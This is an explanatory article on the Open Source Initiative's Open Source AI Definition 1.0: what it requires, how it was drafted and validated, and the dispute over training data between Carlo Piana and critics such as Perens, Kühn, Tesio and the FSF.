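# The Open Source AI Definition 1.0 after its release, and Carlo Piana's defence of it

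## What does the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 require, and what was Carlo Piana's part in it?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for deciding whether an AI system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2024), a nonprofit founded in 1998, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Programmers know OSI mainly for the Open Source Definition (OSD), its ten criteria for software, and for approving the licences that meet them. Carlo Piana, a lawyer from Milan, chaired OSI's board during the year of public drafting and has since publicly defended the definition.

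Both definitions rest on four freedoms, which OSI took from the older Free Software Definition: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. In software, access to the source code and a licence (mainly a copyright licence) secure these freedoms. In *The Open Source AI Definition*, slides for a conference on open source law, Piana (2024) counts nine and a half of the ten OSD criteria as rules about licensing. The remaining half-criterion, part of the second, concerns source code, and this is where AI causes the difficulty.

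The label also has legal consequences in the European Union. By Piana's summary, the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or belong to certain categories such as chatbots and deepfakes. The Act also lifts some duties from providers of openly licensed general-purpose models. A company therefore has a reason to call its model open source even if its terms restrict what users may do.

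### The preferred form for changing a model

The second OSD criterion requires a program to come with its source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". A compiled program, which is a file of machine instructions, is not enough because hardly anyone could change it in practice.

A trained model has no obvious counterpart to source code. Its developer writes software that prepares a large body of data and trains the model on it. Training produces the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's output. Someone who wants to change the model might train the existing weights further on new data or repeat the whole training with different data, and the two methods require different materials. According to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when OSI began its work nobody had a clear answer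 about which form of a model was preferred for modifying it. OSI contrasts AI with the Linux kernel, which people write line by line. They can reliably rebuild the kernel from its source, but even the creators of a large language model struggle to repeat its training and get the same result. OSI concludes that training data is not a model's source code, but OSI's critics dispute this.

### What a developer must publish

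The Open Source Initiative's final text requires a developer to provide all three components of the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system.

The first is data information, an account of the training data detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared, and explain where it came from, its scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also provide two lists, one of all publicly available training data and one of all training data available from third parties, whether free or for a fee, and say where to get the data in each. The description and lists must be available under OSI-approved terms.

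The second is the complete source code for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences. It must fully specify how the developer processed the data and carried out the training. If the developer used them, it also includes the settings for the training run, the testing code, the model architecture, and supporting tools such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model handles. The OSD has no such requirement for compilers, the tools that turn source code into a working program. OSI says this is because compilers follow common standards, so a programmer doesn't need the original developer's copy, whereas training code has no standard form.

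The third is the parameters, under OSI-approved terms. OSI says a release might include checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and the final state of the optimizer (the software that adjusts the weights). The definition says "terms" instead of "licences" because lawyers do not yet know whether copyright or any other right covers model weights. OSI takes no position on that question, but it expects the weights to come with an explicit statement that they are freely available to all.

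These conditions apply to a whole system, a model, or the weights alone. A company that publishes only its weights has released an open-weight model, which does not count as open source under version 1.0 because the data information and code are missing. A developer may require that modified versions keep the same terms, as some software licences do. It may not limit who uses the system or for what purpose, and Piana objects to the terms of Meta's Llama models partly because they impose such limits. The same rule excludes restrictions that a developer might want for safety reasons. OSI treats responsible use as a separate discussion, partly a matter for government regulation.

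Two phrases in the data rule are open to interpretation. OSI explains "skilled person" as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task, an idea familiar to lawyers. Version 1.0 does not define "substantially equivalent" or provide a test for it, so it is unclear how closely a rebuilt model would have to match the original's accuracy, behaviour or faults.

### Four classes of training data

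In its FAQ, OSI sorts training data into four classes by the legal limits on sharing it. An open source AI system may use data from any of them, but the developer's duty differs by class.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare | Share the data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it remains available | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
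| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

OSI allows the class of unshareable data because the law often permits training on material that nobody may redistribute. Privacy and copyright are the usual obstacles to sharing. Much Indigenous knowledge also has protections that are incompatible with open licences, and a work in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. OSI argues that if every open source model had to come with all its training data, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers would continue to train on data that cannot be shared.

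The scheme is stricter on one point than the definition it explains. Version 1.0 does not expressly require developers to share open data. If a company owns a dataset outright and could lawfully publish it but never has, a complete description seems to be enough under the definition's wording. Under OSI's explanation, the company has to share the data, and elsewhere in the same answers OSI counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. The definition is the text that the board adopted, so a developer could argue that it allows such data to stay private.

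A hospital is the standard case for the unshareable class. Suppose that one trains a model to predict which patients will need readmission within a month of going home. It uses its own patients' records, together with a set of anonymised discharge notes that it bought from a data company. To meet version 1.0 it would have to publish:

- a description of the records: which wards and years they come from, how many patients they cover, and the patients' ages and diagnoses
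- the rules by which staff included or left out a record, how they decided that a case counted as a readmission, and how they removed names and dealt with missing entries
- the name of the purchased dataset and where others can buy it
- the code that cleaned the records, trained the model and runs it, with the settings
- the weights, under terms that let anyone use them for any purpose, including an insurer whose plans the hospital dislikes

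The records stay in the hospital. A second hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, run the published code on it and train its own version. It could also train the finished weights further. OSI also suggests dropping the unshareable data and retraining on the rest, but here that would leave only the purchased notes. Researchers who suspected the original model of bias against some group of patients could test the weights and read the description, but they could not go through the records to find the cause.

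### How OSI drafted the definition

OSI spent 2022 and most of 2023 on research, holding podcasts, panels and webinars. In early 2023, according to the Open Source Initiative, it proposed a drafting process that would finish in 2025. Partner organisations found this too slow because companies were already misusing the term and EU regulators might write their own definition. Public drafting began in October 2023. Do Big Good, which OSI hired to run it, brought in more than 50 volunteers, first at workshops and then in online groups. In early 2024 four of these groups each took one system and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The votes rated training datasets "maybe required". OSI required only the components that ranked above them, a choice it calls arbitrary, and then had volunteers check whether the resulting rule sorted existing systems sensibly.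 On 21 June 2024 the board set the directors' meeting in Raleigh that October as the deadline and attached conditions, which the Open Source Initiative (2024) published in its minutes. The definition needed support from organisations that deploy AI, from end users and from people whom AI decisions affect (OSI's later account adds developers), and it had to offer real examples of systems that qualify. Two directors, Josh Berkus and Aeva Black, voted against the motion, and Pamela Chestek abstained.

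### Piana's role

Piana practises information technology law at the firm Array and was general counsel of the Free Software Foundation Europe for more than ten years. He joined OSI's board in April 2022, according to Array (2023), and became its vice secretary. Maracke (2023), in *A personal letter from Catharina Maracke, Chair of the Open Source Initiative*, announced that he would take over as chair on 9 October 2023. Public drafting opened about a week later, so his time as chair coincided almost exactly with the drafting of the text.

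Piana oversaw that work more than he carried it out. He is not listed among the members of the four working groups or the volunteers who reviewed systems. When the directors met in Raleigh on 27 October 2024, they formally thanked Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, and Mer Joyce of Do Big Good. Piana moved the resolution adopting version 1.0, Tracy Hinds seconded it, and the other directors present approved it, according to the minutes of the Open Source Initiative (2024). Of the two who had opposed the June motion, Berkus was absent and Black was no longer listed as a director.

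The release announcement, published the next day, quotes Piana as chair of the OSI board. He called the drafting process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" and said the board was confident that the result met the standards of the OSD. Not everyone who took part agreed. OSI's own report on the process includes complaints that the voting was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. In his slides, Piana acknowledged that OSI had lost a board member, some funding and a lot of sleep that year, though the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had contributed $250,000.

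In the same slides Piana dates the end of his chairmanship to 28 October, the day of the release, but the formal date was 1 November. The board had elected Hinds to succeed him on 20 September, and Piana had seconded the motion, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). That was more than five weeks before the release, so the handover cannot have been a response to the definition's reception. At the September meeting the directors also made Piana one of two board representatives on OSI's AI Committee, which oversees the definition's maintenance.

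The Open Source Initiative (2024) lists Piana among the directors for the next board meeting, which Hinds opened on 22 November. Piana has remained on the board since. The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) lists him as the winner of one of two seats elected by OSI's affiliated organisations. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-04-17 Board Meeting* (2026) lists him as present at that meeting, which Hinds called to order. Hinds's term ran until September 2026, and the Open Source Initiative now lists Hinds among its former directors. Piana's term runs to 28 February 2029, according to his Open Source Initiative profile, *Carlo Piana*, where he names continued work on AI and the fight against "open washing" among his aims for the board.

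## Who endorsed the definition, and which AI models passed OSI's test?

In its report on the drafting process, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists 21 organisations that backed version 1.0 at its release, grouped by the kinds of stakeholder whose support the board had required. The developers included EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; LLM360, which publishes language models with their training materials; and Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many companies train on. OSI counted Mozilla, the software company SUSE, the Eclipse Foundation and the online marketplace Mercado Libre as deployers, and Bloomberg, Nextcloud and the French government's digital directorate as end users. Three university open source offices formed a separate academic group.

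The only two organisations representing people affected by AI were OpenForum Europe and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which both promote open technology. OSI's description of this group allows for advocates, but its examples are people refused a loan and artists whose work ends up in training data, and no organisation on the list represents either.

Thirteen individuals also signed, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Percy Liang of Stanford. Eight of the thirteen had served in the working groups that voted on what developers must publish, so they were partly endorsing their own work. EleutherAI and LLM360 also had an interest, since they made three of the five models that passed OSI's test.

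The list has since grown to about 170 names, according to the Open Source Initiative. Endorsing the definition does not oblige anyone to release anything or to stop calling other models open source. Many entries give only a person and an employer, so it is unclear whether Mastercard, for example, has taken a position or one of its staff has. Some of the statements are about drafts. Kaiyuanshe, a Chinese open source association, supports the first release candidate, and SUSE praises "the progress made". The Open Source Business Alliance, a German trade body, credits the definition with accepting synthetic or aggregated datasets as a substitute for the real ones, but the final text does not mention such substitutes.

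### Reservations and absences

Several of the better-known endorsers qualified their support. OpenForum Europe said that some aspects of the text "will require further work" and expected the idea of data information to change with the technology. It thought the current level of detail was good enough for most existing systems. It especially welcomed the yes-or-no test, because degrees of openness would blur whether users have the four freedoms. Bloomberg supported OSI's "initial efforts". Liang was glad that version 1.0 required the complete data-processing code, which he considers the main driver of model quality, but wanted to see developers apply the definition to real models before saying more.

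In the release announcement from the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla conceded that the rule on training data "may not be a perfect place to be", but argued that a purer standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps its own standard for technology that serves the public, promised only to "build on this foundational work" when it updated that standard, so it remained free to ask for more than OSI does. OSI accepts this and, in defending its data rule, cites the alliance's standard as an example of one with extra requirements.

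None of the published statements came from Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, although employees of the first three sat in the working groups. Some companies told OSI that the fast, fully public process had left them no time to get an official position approved by management, so silence did not always mean disagreement.

Meta objected to the definition in public. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not cover the complexity of current models. The company said it would keep working with OSI. In that statement, Meta did not identify a requirement it considered wrong, and OSI also gives the complexity of AI as its reason for writing a new definition. According to Mobile World Live, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, told the *Financial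 Times* that Google and Microsoft had stopped calling such models open source but that talks with Meta had failed. By April 2025 Meta was calling its Llama 4 models open weight, according to a Euronews report that OSI reproduces among its press mentions.

OpenUK, a British body for open technology, is led by a critic of the definition. Its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition "did not gain support". That is too sweeping, since the definition has 170 endorsers, but it fairly describes the response of the companies behind the most widely used models. The report also describes a shift in language from "open source" to "open weight", which is the distinction OSI had asked developers to make.

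### The results

OSI's second condition was that real systems had to meet the definition. During the validation phase, mostly in May 2024, volunteers checked systems that their makers described as open. OSI names 13 systems under review, counting LLM360's two models as one, and also reports a result for StarCoder2.

| System and developer | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Three from EleutherAI, one from Samsung | Passed |
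| OLMo (AI2) | Two from Google | Passed |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360) | One from LLM360 | Passed |
| T5 (Google) | One from the University of Tartu | Passed |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | One from BLOOM's governance group, one from Tartu | Would probably pass with other legal terms |
| Falcon (TII) | One each from Nutanix and LINAGORA | Would probably pass with other legal terms |
| StarCoder2 (BigCode) | None listed | Would probably pass with other legal terms |
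| Llama 2 (Meta) | Two from Meta, one academic, one consultant | Failed |
| Grok (xAI) | Two with no link to xAI | Failed |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | One from Samsung | Failed |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | One each from the OpenInfra Foundation, LINAGORA and Oxford | Failed |
| Arctic (Snowflake) | One academic | None reported |
| OpenCV | One from Oasis Software Technology | None reported |
| Viking (Silo AI) | One academic | None reported |

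OSI has described the middle group differently at different times. It wrote in its report on the process that BLOOM, Falcon and StarCoder2 "would pass" if their licences changed, and in its FAQ that they "would probably pass". OSI does not explain how StarCoder2 got a result when it is not among the reviewed systems.

### Pythia and Llama 2 under the three requirements

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI built for research. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, a collection of text that it had assembled from 22 sources. Pythia meets the requirement for data information because EleutherAI's published papers describe what the Pile contains and how it was filtered. The definition requires a full description of the training data and where to find its sources, but not the data itself. If developers had to release the data, Pythia could have lost its status over a legal challenge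 to the Pile in the United States, which OSI acknowledges. For the code, EleutherAI published its training library, GPT-NeoX, and the settings for each model. It released the weights under the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence, along with more than a hundred checkpoints from each training run.

Meta disclosed much less about Llama 2. Its paper describes the training data as a mix of publicly available text but does not list the datasets, so nobody could use it to assemble a similar collection. Meta released code for running the model but not the code used to prepare the data and train the model. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission and, as Fortune (2023) reported, nobody may use Llama 2 to improve other large language models. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI objected that such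 terms discriminate against particular users and purposes, both of which the OSD forbids. When version 1.0 came out, Maffulli likewise told Euronews (2024) that Meta failed because of its terms of use and distribution.

Llama 2 therefore fails on all three counts. Its licence would rule it out whether the definition demanded every training document or ignored data altogether, so it is a poor guide to what OSI requires on data. Participants in OSI's forum complained at the time that analysing Llama was a waste of effort because it could never pass.

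### How the reviewers worked

The review began with Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM and OpenCV, the four systems that the working groups had already studied. According to *Report of working group document review*, members looked for the legal document covering each component on OSI's checklist, then had to judge whether it let people use, study, modify and share that component. The developers' own staff helped with these four systems. For most of the later systems, volunteers worked alone, and most of them never finished.

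*Initial Report on Definition Validation* (Joyce, 2024) describes the problems with the review. Developers scatter their code over several repositories and their documentation over papers and blog posts, and no single page shows which terms apply to which part. Some checklist items combined several things, such as training, validation and testing code, so a reviewer might find a licence for one but not the others. Six of the eleven required components could also come under terms other than an OSI-approved licence if those terms were "compliant" or "conformant" with the OSD, and reviewers asked for more guidance on how to judge that.

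OLMo is the clearest example of the difficulty. Amanda Casari, who reviewed it with a Google colleague, wrote that they "did not feel equipped" to decide whether terms for anything other than software met the standard. OSI nevertheless lists OLMo as having passed. The organisers classed Mixtral as failing because of an outside index of language models that someone pointed them to, not because of its three reviewers' own search. The index indicated that Mistral had not released its data-processing code under an approved licence. When later asked for a final write-up, Joyce replied that the project had not got much further without the developers' participation.

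Some reviewers worked for the developers of the systems they reviewed. LLM360 put its own system through the process voluntarily, according to slides for a June 2024 meeting from the Open Source Initiative (2024), and OSI's report describes the result as self-certified. The organisers' rule was that at least one reviewer should have no connection with the system, and LLM360's review did not meet it. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. These ties may not have changed the results, because anyone can inspect what EleutherAI and LLM360 published, and Llama 2 did not pass even though two Meta employees helped review it. But the passes for Amber and CrystalCoder rely on LLM360's assessment of its own work.

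The volunteers also did all these reviews before the final text, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, whose data requirements covered scope, origin, labelling and cleaning. Version 1.0 added a list of public data and a list of third-party data. A model that passed in May would need another check against those lists, and OSI has not reported doing one.

### Was the test circular?

OSI began the validation phase with the working hypothesis that a definition that did not require the training dataset would include Pythia and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. If one of those three had passed, OSI would have had reason to change the criteria. Pythia's pass and Llama's failure are therefore weak evidence that the criteria are right, since OSI was choosing criteria that gave this result.

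There is a reasonable case for this approach, since people often test a proposed definition against examples they already feel sure about, and a rule that called Llama 2 open source would have been useless to OSI. A forum reply in *Report on working group recommendations* described the work as exploratory research, begun after months of vague discussion had led nowhere. The plan was to identify the required components in a sample of systems, check whether they were available, generalise from the results and then seek endorsements. Systems outside the hypothesis could have provided a more independent check. Falcon, Arctic and Viking were candidates, but two of the three have no reported result. T5 and OLMo passed, though OSI had not named them in advance.

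The sample was also limited to systems whose developers described them as open. OSI gave this explanation when a participant quoted in *Report from BLOOM working group* asked why it was studying BLOOM when the model's licence was proprietary.

A bigger gap is that the validation did not test whether the data information would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system, which is its purpose. A forum participant asked about this and was told that the exercise was testing the hypothesis that the listed descriptions and code, if available, would be sufficient information. But reviewers only looked for documents. Nobody trained a new model from a qualifying model's published materials and compared the two. The participant wanted to see even a toy example of such a rebuild, and OSI's report on the exercise does not include one.

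### Who decides whether a system qualifies

When OSI released version 1.0, it said the text offered a standard for "community-led, open and public evaluations" of AI systems. It now says in its FAQ that it will "continue to validate only legal documents", and that the 2024 results were part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind". The two positions are compatible on a strict reading, because OSI never said it would run the evaluations itself, but readers could still expect somebody to run them. In its report, OSI called working out how to extend the checks to more systems "the next exercise", and planned to continue validation with other organisations in 2025.

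OSI gives two reasons for its policy. The 2024 exercise showed that outsiders cannot review a system without its developer's help, and OSI has never reviewed individual software projects either. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a user can usually tell that a program is open source if it comes with its source code and an approved licence, but cannot tell from an approved licence on a model's weights whether the description of the data is detailed enough or the training code is complete. A reply in OSI's forum thread on draft 0.0.8 made a similar point, saying that for machine learning OSI "can't simply review licenses" because each component may have its own terms.

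Under the present policy, developers judge whether their own systems meet the definition, and anyone may dispute their claims. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, had earlier reported that the Mixtral models "failed to pass OSI testing", which suggested that OSI had ruled on them.

### Models called open in 2025 and 2026

Gabriel Toscano, then a master's student in public policy at Duke University whom OSI mentored, studied how developers use the word "open". For an October 2025 talk, summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Toscano collected the public details of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The search picked up models tagged "open" or "open source", and Toscano also looked at the licences that major AI companies use.

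Nearly 60% of the models labelled open had no stated licence, so users could not easily tell what they were allowed to do. About 23% used Apache 2.0, the most common OSI-approved licence, followed by MIT. Some developers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which are unsuited to software. Most models were adapted from existing ones, most often from Alibaba's Qwen family. A growing minority had custom licences that use the language of the four freedoms and then restrict them. One Qwen licence limits use in products with more than 100 million active users, and DeepSeek and Grok licences refer to acceptable-use policies that the companies can change later. OSI makes the same complaint about newer Llama terms, which also exclude people in the European Union, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

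Toscano described the study's search results as noisy and put the sample at roughly a tenth of all models on Hugging Face. Based on OSI's later figure of more than two million models, it would be about a hundredth. The study did not set out to judge whether any model was truly open, so it cannot show how many meet the definition. It does show that most developers who use the word leave out even the licence, the easiest requirement to meet. Toscano has since become OSI's Open Source AI Fellow and returned to the subject at the 2026 conference, according to Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

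OSI names examples despite its policy on individual systems. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) presents AI2's OLMo as open source AI with entirely open training data, and says that IBM and DeepSeek are gradually releasing more of the code for Granite and R1. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, rates OLMo far more open than Llama and finds little of Llama open except the weights. The index grades models on a scale, so a high rating does not mean a model passes OSI's yes-or-no test.

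Few of the most popular models come close to meeting the definition. OSI notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that half of the ten most used open models have an OSI-approved licence, but says this does not mean they meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" OSI asks for. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, however, points to a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. The model appears to be Apertus, which the European index also lists. His description makes Apertus a strong candidate, but whether it meets the definition would depend on its licences and on how fully the consortium documented the data.

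## How has Piana defended the definition, and how do critics answer?

Piana's own public defence of version 1.0 is short. It consists of a statement in the release announcement, a reply on OSI's forum, his slides for EOLE 2024 (the conference on open source law) and a remark to a reporter, all from the last three months of 2024. The longer arguments about training data are in OSI's FAQ, which does not name him.

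He also spoke as an officer of OSI, whose directors sign an agreement to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent", according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. Hinds, who succeeded him as chair, said in 2025 that the wording was five years old, so it covered all of Piana's time on the board. Piana moved the resolution that adopted the definition, and nothing on record suggests that he privately disagreed with it, but the agreement would have required him to support it publicly even if he had.

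### The fairness of the process

In the Open Source Initiative's announcement, Piana called the drafting process thorough, inclusive and fair. His own board had commissioned the process, and he said that it had kept to the board's principles and that staff had followed the board's directives "faithfully". The Open Source Initiative's report on the process lists the opposite view without comment. Critics complained about the voting and the choice of volunteers, and some saw no consensus in the results.

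The claim of inclusiveness has the best support. Everyone who volunteered got a role, the volunteers came from nearly 30 countries, and OSI moved the work online after people complained that in-person workshops shut them out. The complaint of biased selection is partly about this outreach, since Do Big Good deliberately recruited women, people of colour and people from Asia and the Global South. Bradley Kühn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, asked in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) where the painters, novelists, actors and musicians were, given that developers train models on their work.

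OSI says it used the votes to gauge priorities and never meant them as democratic representation. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote minus one on a component, but members of the later groups could not, and nobody pointed this out until September 2024. OSI then recounted without the negative votes and got the same results. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer and one of the most persistent critics, argues that OSI ignored working groups that had favoured open training data. The "maybe required" rating does not quite support his claim, but it does not show that the groups rejected open data either.

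The charge of haste is harder to answer. Piana's slides describe a plan to build consensus before beginning the collaborative work. "Then hell broke loose", he writes, and OSI "hastened going public". OSI considered its position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process, yet it did not bring 18 experts to Paris to discuss data until 10 and 11 October 2024, less than three weeks before the release. Their recommendations went into a separate white paper, and the release did not depend on it. OSI has since conceded that the pace sometimes hindered consensus and that a future process should take longer. This is hard to reconcile with calling the process "thorough", at least on training data.

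### The argument in Piana's slides

The fullest statement of Piana's reasoning is the EOLE presentation. Piana argues as follows:

1. Open source is a means to an end, which is "frictionless, permissionless innovation". The four freedoms make that possible.
2. In software, the freedoms depend on access to source code and on licences, mainly of copyright. The term "open source" is therefore a synecdoche, the name of a part that stands for the whole.
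3. A model has no source code, and training data is not an equivalent.
4. It is unclear which intellectual property right, if any, controls a model's weights or architecture. Licences "are not central any more".
5. The OSD consists almost entirely of rules about licences, plus half a rule about source code, and "nothing of this makes sense anymore in AI". People who care about open source have to go back to the freedoms and work out what secures them for a model.

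Piana makes these points in slides, so he mostly asserts them without arguing for them. Critics object to what he says about data, licences and the OSD, but few dispute his account of what open source is for.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the OSD and co-founded OSI, thinks writing a new definition was a mistake. He told Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that the existing OSD applies to AI and that OSI should have published a procedure for applying it. He considers the training data to be the source code, even for a system that keeps learning and whose source code would therefore keep growing.

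Piana overstates how little of the OSD survives. The OSD's ban on discrimination, for instance, already rules out the limits on use that he objects to in Llama's licence. Licences also matter more in OSI's practice than he suggests in his slides. Version 1.0 requires approved terms for the weights, and OSI now says it will validate only legal documents. Piana could more carefully claim that an approved licence is no longer enough.

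Piana also writes that AI systems, unlike models, have source code, but that its impact is zero. He presumably means that the code alone gives little control over a trained model. Taken literally, the remark conflicts with version 1.0, which requires the complete code for training and data processing.

Perens's alternative, a procedure for applying the OSD to models, would still require deciding what the OSD's second criterion, the preferred form for making changes, means for something that nobody wrote line by line. Version 1.0 is largely an answer to that question. Perens has a different answer, which he would have had to defend in a procedure just as in a definition.

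### Is training data the source code?

OSI argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, contrasting it with the Linux kernel, which people write by hand and can reliably rebuild. Training data does differ from source code in some ways, but under the OSD, source code is the form a developer would choose to work from, regardless of whether a person wrote it or whether a rebuild gives identical results.

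Whether a developer needs the training data depends on the change they want to make. Someone who wants a model to handle Italian contracts better would normally start from the weights and train them further on Italian contracts, without looking at the original data. A developer would want the data to find out why a model repeats a falsehood, or to build a version that never learned from certain websites. Perens and Piana each give a general answer that fits only some of these cases.

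Kühn believes that freely licensed, public training sets are "the ideal and preferred form for modification". He mainly objects that without them the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a model. The Open Source Initiative replies that the Open Source Definition never required reproducibility for software either. It made reproducible builds possible, and data information is supposed to do the same for AI. But anyone who has a program's source code can at least attempt the build, whereas an outsider has to find a substitute for any training data the developer withholds.

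Giacomo Tesio, a critic who writes on an Italian mailing list about technology and society, sees this as a question of equal treatment. In *OSI continua a censurare anche ex-post*, Tesio points out that OSI rejects software licences that structurally favour the licensor over everyone else, and asks why a definition of open source AI may let the original developer keep an advantage no one else can have. Tesio says, for example, that only someone with the training dataset can reduce a language model's vocabulary. Whether or not that is true, developers who keep their data can remove a suspect document and retrain on everything else, which outsiders cannot do.

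The opening post in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* makes the related objection that for many models most of the work is collecting and curating the data, and outsiders cannot contribute to a dataset they cannot see. This is awkward for Piana because, if the objection is right, the definition falls short of his own aim of innovation without permission.

OSI's own FAQ further weakens Piana's position. It says that everyone should have the same ability as the original developers to modify a system and build on it, and it counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. If shareable data belongs there, unshareable data would seem to belong there too, and the reason for leaving it out is that it can't legally be shared. That may be a good reason, but it differs from Piana's, which is that training data was never the equivalent of source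 code.

### Piana's reply to the Free Software Foundation

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which maintains the older definition from which OSI took the four freedoms, announced its preliminary view on 22 October 2024, six days before OSI released its definition. The FSF wrote in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) that it would call a machine-learning application free only if its software was free and if the training data, with the scripts that go with it, respected every user in line with the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, though using it could be "ethically excusable".

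The forum thread's first poster welcomed this as a rebuke to the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The only person to reply, who was Piana according to Tesio, called that reading too hasty. The OSI forum's index dates the thread's last activity to 24 October, so the reply was written before the board adopted version 1.0.

Piana argued that OSI and the FSF agreed on the fundamental point, that training data is not source code in the usual sense. He found the rest of the FSF's statement close to OSI's position as well. He reasoned that the FSF normally treats "free" and "moral" as the same thing, so it had admitted a grey area by calling some nonfree applications excusable. He also wrote that the FSF was not saying "in unequivocal terms" that developers must distribute training data with the four freedoms.

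He was right that the FSF does not simply equate data with source code, as it describes machine-learning applications as only partly software, but he was wrong about what it requires of training data. In its October statement, the FSF said its criteria would require that users have the four freedoms over the raw training data. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, told Cassel the following month that the position had not changed. In slides for the FOSDEM conference in February 2025, the FSF repeated that training data should be free and added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch.

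The excuse for medical systems applies to using them, and the FSF would still withhold the label in every such case. A hospital's diagnostic model trained on private records could be open source for OSI and nonfree for the FSF, even if both thought doctors should use it. The difference is therefore narrower than the tone of the debate suggests, but it matters to anyone who relies on the label to know what they will receive.

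Piana ended more modestly, writing that no one has "Truth (capital T) in their pocket" and that OSI was making "a humble effort" in largely uncharted territory. He added that OSI was not expressing its members' personal opinions. Tesio says that OSI deleted a detailed rebuttal from the thread. Only the opening post and Piana's reply remain, which fits Tesio's account but does not show who removed the rebuttal or why.

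### Data that a developer may use but not share

Medical data is OSI's best-known reason for allowing exceptions. The two sides disagree about whether a system that depends on patient records should have the same name as one that anyone can rebuild completely. Critics mostly accept the facts about medical data, and nobody in the dispute is asking hospitals to publish the records.

OSI's broader point, that the law often lets developers train on a work but not redistribute it, applies to far more data. EU copyright law, for example, allows text and data mining of many works that the developer has no right to republish. A strict rule would therefore place a real burden on developers who had broken no law, but this does not show that a description of the data gives users the same freedom as the data.

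It is less certain than OSI suggests that a stricter definition would have confined open source AI to a tiny niche. Cassel points to three developments from 2024 that suggest the niche was growing: AI2's models with open training data, a set of small language models for which the chipmaker AMD published all the training details, and a dataset of more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text from the French company Pleias. These show that such models are feasible, but they don't prove that developers could match the best proprietary systems under a strict rule, since one of AMD's models has just a billion parameters. Few popular models meet even the present definition, so a stricter one might have excluded fewer well-known examples than OSI feared.

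The Digital Public Goods Alliance welcomed version 1.0, but Cassel reports that the alliance planned to propose a stricter rule for its own standard, which would continue to require open training data.

Allowing training data that is for sale is harder to defend than allowing medical data, because no privacy law prevents sharing it. OSI compares such data to a part that people have to buy to build an open hardware design. The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* objects that owners of valuable archives will either refuse to license them or charge so much that the OSD's ban on discrimination becomes a "mockery". The hardware comparison works if anyone can buy the dataset on similar terms, but version 1.0 does not limit the price, and an owner may be willing to sell only to one large company.

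Johnston goes further, saying that OSI sorts data into four classes "only to accept any data, or none". He has a point about publication, because a model trained only on unshareable records can qualify even if its developer releases no data. But he leaves out the duty to describe those records in detail, which most developers of open-weight models do not meet. Johnston also argues that outsiders need transparent data to check a model for bias and unauthorised material. A description may help them decide where to look, but it is not enough to confirm whether either is present.

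### The model that reproduces Linux

In June 2024 a participant in OSI's forum tried to show with an experiment that the drafts neglected the legal status of training data. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes how the participant trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on version 1.0 of the Linux kernel from 1994. The five-million-parameter model memorised the kernel's source code and could reproduce it.

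The kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes modified versions to keep them under the same licence. The author released the model's weights, and all the code for collecting the data and training the model, under the MIT licence, which has no such condition. The author said the result complied fully with draft 0.0.8 of the definition. If so, a developer could turn GPL code into MIT code by passing it through a model. The author compared this to compressing a program's source files, leaving out 5% of them, and claiming the right to choose a new licence for the rest.

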